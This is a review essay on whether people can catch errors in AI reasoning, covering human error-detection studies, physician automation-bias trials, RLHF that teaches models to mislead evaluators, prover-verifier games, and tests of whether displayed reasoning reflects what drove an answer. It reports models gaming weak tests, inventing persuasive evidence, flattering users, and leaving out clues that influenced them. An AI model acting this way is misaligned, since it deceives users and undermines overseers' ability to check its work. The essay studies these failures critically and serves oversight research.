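### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Lim and colleagues found almost the opposite for plain text. They recruited 50 people through university classes and used GPT-5 to solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. In the error-finding task, each person judged one problem six times, once in each format, and only some versions contained planted errors. The formats included plain steps, plans, subproblems and a general template applied to the problem.

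The table below gives the number of answers behind each result. An error counts as detected if the person chose a step or selected "I cannot determine". Either response counts as a false alarm if there was no error. The figures for location include only people who chose a step.

| Format | Errors detected | Faulty step located | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
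| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Majority of several chains | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

People detected more than 90% of errors in every reasoning format. When the reasoning was written as plain steps, they located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms 7.7% of the time. When it was written as a plan followed by its solution, these rates were 57.1% and 19.2%.

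The difference in false alarms is three answers, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about four times in ten. The difference in location is less likely to be chance (p is about 0.004, treating the answers as independent). But the researchers planted errors in only six solutions in each of these two formats, so about four people saw each one. Errors that were awkward to place in two of the six plans could account for most of the nine wrong locations. A plan also introduces ideas that the solution repeats, so some readers may have found the error but pointed to the wrong occurrence.

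People may have caught so many of the errors partly because they saw the same problem six times. Someone who had read a correct version could notice that a later one used a different number, without checking which number was right. People using a chatbot usually can't make this comparison because they see only one version.

Lim and colleagues' claim that people preferred formats that were worse for checking rests mostly on small counts of false alarms. The plan was the most popular format overall, but it received only two more votes than plain steps. More people named subproblems than plain steps as the best format for locating errors (13 against 10), and people did locate 19 of 21 errors with subproblems. In the arithmetic experiment, people rated the graph highest for finding errors and also did best with it, so their ratings agreed with their performance.

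Lim and colleagues also asked a question that bears more directly on overreliance. On a separate problem, people rated whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). They expected to do less checking of their own when they saw more developed reasoning, with average ratings of 1.84 for the direct answer, 2.44 for plain steps and 2.64 for the plan.

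The two experiments probably disagree about plain text because they compared it with different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how they displayed it, adding colours, placing the problem alongside and summarising the figures. Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning by prompting GPT-5 in six different ways, then showed all the results as lists of steps without those aids. Clearer presentation of a short solution could help people find errors even if adding a plan or a template does not. Perhaps only some of the features in the interactive displays mattered. The summary of figures alone would make it easier to spot a number that didn't match the problem.

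### Missing steps, agreeable verdicts and confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied moral judgements, where a reader can recheck a suspicious step less easily than in arithmetic. The researchers showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. A quarter of the situations came with sound reasoning. For the rest, the researchers removed a step that the verdict depended on, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

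People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. The false alarm rate was 15.5%. Omissions are probably hardest to find because readers have to work out that something is absent, while the other errors are on the page. But people also leave out obvious steps in ordinary conversation, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed a gap and not considered it an error.

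AI models had similar difficulty with the same task. When asked a general question about errors, a model detected 31% of omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises increased those rates to 90% and 50%. The researchers did not try this instruction on people, who might respond similarly.

Participants missed a third of the invented details, even though they had the picture in front of them and could see that an object mentioned in the reasoning was not there. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness or law often has nothing comparable to look at, and so may catch fewer inventions than these participants did.

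People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning (the correlation was −0.29). People may read less critically when they like the conclusion, or finding an error may have made them agree less with it, especially since they answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues got better evidence by showing each situation to some people with the verdict that human annotators had given and to others with the opposite verdict. The table shows how many people reported an error.

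| Reasoning | Verdict matched the annotators' | Verdict was the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Step missing | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict matched the annotators' view, people missed nearly half of the contradictions but also raised far fewer false alarms. Subtracting the false alarm rate from each detection rate gives 27, 51 and 47 percentage points when the verdict matched, and 21, 55 and 51 when it did not. By this measure, people were about equally good at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning in both cases. The verdict seems mainly to have changed how readily they reported an error.

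This readiness is partly reasonable. A person who is sure that a verdict is wrong has grounds to suspect the argument for it, even without finding the faulty step, so some of the 27% may not have been careless. A wrong answer is more dangerous when the reader is inclined to agree with it or has no opinion, but the experiment provides little evidence about such cases because people mostly disagreed with the wrong verdicts.

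Park and colleagues also varied the wording, adding phrases such as "might" or "perhaps" to some chains and "definitely" or "clear" to others. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. The researchers conclude that confident wording makes people less likely to detect errors. However, these three figures average 46%, well below the average of 58% for the three types of error, so they appear to include chains without errors too. Some of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. The researchers report that the effect was largest for missing steps, which fits their interpretation, since people who overlook a missing step have little except the tone to make them suspicious.

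### Flawed reasoning beside a right answer

Sun and colleagues had 68 people each judge six factual answers, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. The participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Accepting an answer with flawed reasoning is not necessarily a mistake, because the answer can still be correct.

In the Miami example, the displayed answer is correct in both versions, and the paper's description of the materials suggests that this was true of the other questions too. If so, accepting the answer was always the right decision, and the 86% acceptance rate would not be evidence of overreliance. The eight-point drop would mean that flawed reasoning led people to reject more correct answers, about 29 out of 204, compared with about 12 when the reasoning was sound.

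When people don't know the right answer, a contradiction in the reasoning is a good reason to reject the answer they're given and look elsewhere. One participant reported becoming more wary because the final answer seemed right but the reasoning pointed to something else. The experiment can't show whether people would have rejected wrong answers, because it seems to have contained none. Sun and colleagues also asked participants whether the reasoning was correct and consistent with the answer, but the published results don't include the replies, which would have given a detection rate.

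The effect of stated certainty needs to be interpreted with the same caution. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and some with an expression of doubt. People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with certainty, 91% when it ended with neither, and 84% when it ended with doubt. It is worrying that stated certainty had any effect, because it gave people no new evidence, but in this experiment it made them more likely to accept right answers, while doubt made them less likely to.

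It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button. Each arrangement had only 22 or 23 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Reading traces that run to pages

The reasoning in these experiments fits on a screen, but a modern model's raw reasoning trace often doesn't. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 traces with 2,030 sentences in total, an average of 156 each. About 90 sentences per trace made a checkable claim. By comparison, the solutions Lim and colleagues used averaged fewer than four steps.

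To find out how people cope with this much text, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, mostly researchers, engineers and students. Each read an example trace containing errors and described how they looked for them. One first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the places where key assumptions or results appeared, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. Several found the trace too long or disliked the lack of a summary. Four said they could not follow conclusions back to their premises, which was hardest where the model changed direction or revised an earlier claim. Participants checked individual claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

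These readers checked only selected parts of the trace, which is sensible when a full check would take an hour, but they could miss an error by not reading the sentence that contained it. There were only nine readers, and the findings describe their strategies rather than their success, but an inexperienced reader would probably not find the task easier.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspected errors in a trace and draws lines from each claim to the claims that depend on it. They interviewed 16 people who used it on two long traces. One trace had 97 steps and contained a subtraction error. The model wrote that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but did not reduce the thousands digit. A mathematics student traced the wrong answer back to this step. She also found places where the model had arrived at an impossible digit, such as 10, and gone back to correct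 it.

In a planted-error experiment, the error normally stays in the text, so a reader only has to find it. In a long trace, the model may correct a mistake 40 sentences after making it, so a reader who finds the mistake must also work out whether the answer still depends on it.

The other trace shows how an unsupported detail can become harder to recognise. The question was how many times a particular New York Yankees baseball player had batted in 1977. DeepSeek-R1 first hedged its statistics with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". Later, it repeated them as facts, although it had found no new evidence. A careful reader can see this form of confabulation develop, but someone who starts near the end sees only a definite number, and a reasoning summary could easily leave out the early doubt.

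Participants gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate faulty steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than reading plain text alone, but no comparison group read plain text, and the ratings measure people's impressions. The tool's automatic checks flagged 80% of the faulty sentences in the 13 traces, but only 31% of the sentences they flagged were faulty, so the user still has to decide which warnings to believe. One participant said that working out the cause of an error took a "fair amount of reasoning".

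### Why people find more errors here than in hard problems

Length and difficulty are two likely reasons for the gap between these results and those for the exam problems. A reader can examine all of a four-step solution in a minute. Undergraduates know how to multiply, and most adults know roughly where Miami is, but few of the high-school graduates who read solutions to university entrance problems could be sure whether a step in an unfamiliar integral was allowed. Those graduates may have read the faulty line without noticing anything wrong.

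Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. When researchers alter one step and leave the rest alone, the later steps can contradict it, as they do in the Miami example. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually bases the later steps on that mistake, so the reasoning can stay consistent even though the answer is wrong. A model can also misread the question and then do every calculation correctly.

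The instructions also matter, because people in most of these experiments knew they were looking for errors, while someone who asks a chatbot for help is usually looking for an answer. Park and colleagues even asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. None of the experiments varied the length, difficulty or instructions separately, or compared planted errors with natural ones, so the size of each effect is unknown.

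Errors were also far more common than they are likely to be in everyday use. They appeared in 90% of the solutions in the arithmetic experiment, about 75% of the moral judgements, and a little under half of the items that Lim and colleagues used. This affects how much an alarm is worth. If *p* is the share of reasoning that contains an error, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

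share of alarms that are right = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

For the plain steps in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, *d* is 0.92 and *f* is 0.077. If half of the reasoning contains an error, about 92% of alarms are correct. If only 5% does, 39% are correct, or 21% with the rates for a plan followed by its solution. A careful reader of a mostly reliable model would therefore spend much of their effort checking correct steps. After enough false alarms, many people would probably read less closely and catch a smaller share of the errors.

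## Trials with specialists, and with outputs trained to win approval

Most readers in the experiments so far either lacked the knowledge to check a hard answer or were checking something quite simple. Specialists might do better, because they can compare a model's reasoning with what they already know. In several recent medical trials, researchers gave physicians wrong diagnoses from an AI and measured how often the physicians accepted them. Experienced physicians were somewhat less affected, but the wrong diagnoses still lowered accuracy considerably in most of these trials.

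### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

In medicine, overreliance on a machine's advice is usually called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

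Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in gave the diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group with the original recommendations and 73.3% in the group that got some faulty ones. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group was right on only about 62% of the altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger. The course did not solve the problem, and because everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

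In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 56.9% of cases when they could see it and in 40.4% when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. Cases that mislead a model often mislead physicians too, so a trial without a comparison group would exaggerate overreliance if it counted every match.

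Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers based each rating on the average of three other language models' assessments. The group shown this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

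The light gave physicians a reason to doubt particular recommendations without having to find the error in the text themselves. It might help less with mistakes a model makes on its own, because other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves.

### How much experience helps

Wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones, but still greatly reduced their accuracy, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly.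 With wrong ones, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated ratings, not a language model's explanations.

A larger study seems to show much stronger protection against wrong AI answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. An image classifier supplied a diagnosis, and some physicians also saw an explanation of it that GPT-4V wrote afterwards. The classifier's wrong diagnoses barely affected the physicians' accuracy but lowered accuracy among lay people doing an easier task.

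But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since working alone they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. A physician who would have been wrong anyway could adopt the AI's wrong answer without scoring any lower. The result therefore doesn't show that the physicians rejected the advice.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI did. These were more common among 320 medical students than among the physicians, and the paper concluded that expertise makes people more careful. This measure has a similar weakness. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two faulty cases in a row 78% of the time, so would usually count as deferential. Medical students may have scored as more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

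When physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation before making their own, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. But final accuracy was about the same in either order, and a correct suggestion seen early may bring up a condition the physician would not have considered.

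In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. This plausibly explains why experience would help. It also implies that specialists lose the advantage outside their specialty, where they know less.

### Whether the rationale helps a specialist

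Physicians in the dermatology study gained least, on average, from the AI when it came with a written explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 25.8 when they saw only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence. The difference was not statistically significant. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but this is true only of the averages. Written explanations did help physicians' confidence follow their accuracy more closely.

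*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place and added none. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis.

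Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model don't support this very well.

| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
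| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses (30%), and those who saw only a single diagnosis followed 34 of 120 (28%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes. Seeing the reasoning therefore didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. It seems to have made them more willing to accept correct ones, even when the explanation was faulty.

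GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 of the 20 cases right, than when it gave a single diagnosis, with 15 right. One case in 20 is five percentage points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but the researchers found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where correctness was the same in all three formats. The advantage over working without AI also shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6 when they adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts.

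Physicians were clearly worst at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they saw the list of five. This is surprising because arguments for and against an answer made lay readers more cautious. But a ranked list gives alternatives without arguing against the top entry, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest it may also discourage physicians from thinking of conditions not on it.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which physicians saw a model's answer and then its chain of thought. When the answer was misleading, their diagnoses tended to stay the same or get worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 7 to nearly 7,000.

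Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of not following good advice. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of the more urgent alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a similar tool in African clinics, where 115 responses contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to adopt 22% of these fully and 37% partly. A warning that makes clinicians more sceptical of all AI advice could lead them to adopt fewer harmful recommendations but also to reject more good ones.

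### When approval is the reward

Physicians in these trials had to catch errors that a researcher had planted or that a model had happened to make. Training can also change what a model's errors look like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score well. If *a* is the share of outputs that are right, *h* the share of right outputs that people approve and *f* the share of wrong outputs that they approve, then

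approval = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

A model can raise this figure by being right more often (raising *a*) or by making its wrong outputs look better (raising *f*), and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether *f* rises in practice. In their programming experiment, ten students experienced in Python judged whether AI-written programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers used the two easiest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human approval during training. The table compares the students' judgements of programs the model wrote before and after this training.

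| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra errors, because the students could earn up to $9 for a correct judgement, compared with 25 cents in the exam experiment, and on average they used nearly all the time allowed. More time might have helped.

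The students' tests caught fewer errors because the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The untrained model's program failed the student's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made faults harder to find by reading. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, the model improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

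Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with questions about long passages. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge an answer and the model's argument for it. Training the model raised the evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

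Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this second experiment. The training software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could not judge whether an argument was correct, and the model being trained could gain little except by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They tested only one of the two rewards and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

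Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that such cuts are common in training software and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because people often rate chatbot answers that they can't verify. But a developer would normally try to give the model enough information to answer, so the passage experiment provides little evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary training.

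The programming result is more credible. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The critics also measured the untrained model's accuracy at 35%. If about 65% of its programs were wrong, an 18.3-point rise in the acceptance of wrong programs would account for about 12 points of the 14.3-point rise in approval. But the finding is based on ten students, a small model and a simulated reward, so it does not show how much harder RLHF makes it for experienced developers to review code from current models.

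The results from the students and physicians also may not apply to a lawyer checking an argument or a mathematician checking a proof. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and a mathematician can sometimes have a computer verify each step. These checks can expose an error even when the answer is written persuasively.

Evidence from products supports the general concern. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports research by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. However, flattery differs from errors that are hard to find,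 and the public noticed it quickly.

### Solutions trained to be checked

Training might also make errors easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. The weaker model, called the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. In its helpful role, the stronger model, called the prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

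Training against a sneaky prover makes the verifier harder to fool. OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* explains that the prover can easily deceive the verifier at first. The researchers then add those deceptive solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the prover has to find new ways to deceive it. Training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer produce convincing wrong solutions.

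Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As the provers were trained, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, even though no person had taken part in the training. The method can therefore make honest solutions easier to check, but it also makes a model that is trained to deceive better at deceiving people. Most adults could solve the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also get better at checking answers they couldn't work out themselves.

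The model that wrote easier solutions was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' model at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Someone who accepts answers without reading the solutions is better off with the more accurate model.

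Kim and Lee tried to avoid this drawback by splitting the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get answers right. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. Their definition of a checkable solution requires the verifier to accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is right, and to reject every solution with a wrong answer, however persuasive. During training, when a rewrite convinces the verifier more than average, the translator is rewarded if the solver was right and penalized if the solver was wrong.

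On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the older method did not let the model reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of this gap. They did not test the solutions on people, and observed only that the translations became shorter and more structured.

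Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached it.

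## Tests of whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

A model may give sound reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, which matters most when several answers are defensible. Suppose a woman describes a rash and says her sister thinks it is an allergy, and the model gives a sensible argument for an allergy. She would want to know whether the model would have argued just as sensibly for eczema if her sister had suggested that instead.

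Researchers test whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer by changing something in the question, the reasoning trace or the model's internal state, and comparing the output before and after. They have found that displayed reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer. However, some of the most striking figures measure less than they appear to, and the reasoning is more informative on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps.

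### Adding a clue to the question

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The researcher then asks again with a clue pointing to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the clue probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

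mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the clue ÷ all switched answers

The formula leaves out answers that did not switch, because in those cases the clue had no visible influence to report.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team put biases into the prompt, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Those models predate the ones that companies now train to write long reasoning traces.

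In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models using six types of clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clues that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the clue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate that a trace is complete.

Young then gave the same six types of clue to 12 models whose weights are public. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate also varied by type of clue. When a user's opinion had changed their answer, the models mentioned it 53.9% of the time.

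Young also searched for words related to the clue and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. Young interprets this as the models suppressing the information. A simpler explanation is that a reply usually presents only the case for the answer. Either way, a user who sees only the reply would miss most of these mentions. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

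Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that models mentioned clues less often, based on 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the clues pointed to wrong options. When the instructions asked only for step-by-step thinking, the models mentioned the clue in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the clues and deliberately left them out.

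| Study | Models | Trials counted | Clue mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Clue changed the answer | 25% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Clue changed the answer | 39% |
| Young | 12 models with public weights | Clue changed the answer | 39.7% to 89.9% |
| Mehta | 11 models | Every trial with a clue | 2.0% to 57.1% |

Mehta's rates can't be compared with the others because they include trials in which the model ignored the clue. In one example, the question is what GDP stands for, and a tag marks "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "gross domestic product" and doesn't mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to report the clue, even though the tag didn't change the answer.

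When Mehta had not told the models to report clues, they left the clue unmentioned in 3,008 trials. They chose the option it pointed to in only 382 of those trials, or about one in eight. The paper's warning that roughly 80% of influences go unreported therefore doesn't follow from its data. Mehta also searched the models' responses for mentions of the clue, but GPT-5.2's responses can't have included its raw reasoning trace.

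The 99.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the clue was still in the conversation when the model answered the follow-up question. A "yes" shows only that the model could find the clue then. Mehta acknowledges that models may also say yes because the question suggests it. The paper also classifies 317 of the 382 silent cases as denials when asked, which is hard to reconcile with models almost always admitting that they noticed the clue. The follow-up asked about both noticing and influence, so perhaps these models said that they had noticed the clue but that it had not influenced them.

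Mehta also tried instructing the models to look for clues and report them. They then mentioned the clue in every trial of the main experiment, but they were also counted as reporting clues in 150 of the 220 trials (68.2%) that contained none. The models may have made up some of these clues, but Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", without checking the results by hand, so a model that wrote "I notice no hints" could have counted as reporting one.

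In another of Mehta's experiments, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% when models were given the same instruction, and they more often chose the wrong option that the clue pointed to. The questions were not matched between conditions, which could explain part of the change. Still, users who ask a model to list everything that influenced it can't rely on the list.

### Whether leaving out a clue makes reasoning unfaithful

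Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network's computation involves a huge number of small influences, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. Then they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one. In the cases where it changed, the reasoning had helped produce the answer even though it omitted the hint.

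Displayed reasoning can help produce an answer while omitting what prompted that reasoning. A clue pointing to C may lead the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments may then lead it to answer C. Without the clue, the model would have written a different argument. For someone who wants to know whether her sister's opinion affected the answer, that influence is the most important thing the reasoning could omit.

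Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention the clue more often if they get more attempts. With the professor's opinion as the clue, Google's gemma-3-4b-it produced at least one trace that mentioned it in nearly 90% of cases when it had 16 attempts. If *m* is the mention rate in a single attempt, and is the same for every question, then

chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

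A model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the clue in each attempt would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A user normally sees one attempt, so the single-attempt rate is the relevant one. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that tight length limits explain much of the models' failure to mention clues, but they gave the models more attempts rather than a higher length limit for each. Extra attempts made little difference for clues hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern.

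Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a clue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes asking a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments must have been wrong, but a person who asked only one of the questions would not have seen the contradiction. Anyone can easily check for this by asking the reversed question in a new conversation, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

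### Deleting a sentence from the trace

Readers also tend to assume they can follow how one step of a trace led to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 produced for school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write a later sentence again. They used settings that always produce the same output from the same text, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning. If the meanings were very different, the later sentence counted as depending on the deleted one.

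Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They read a trace up to a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. They also saw how the new sentence would begin. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither education nor familiarity with AI made a significant difference. The most popular choice on each question was right only 40% of the time.

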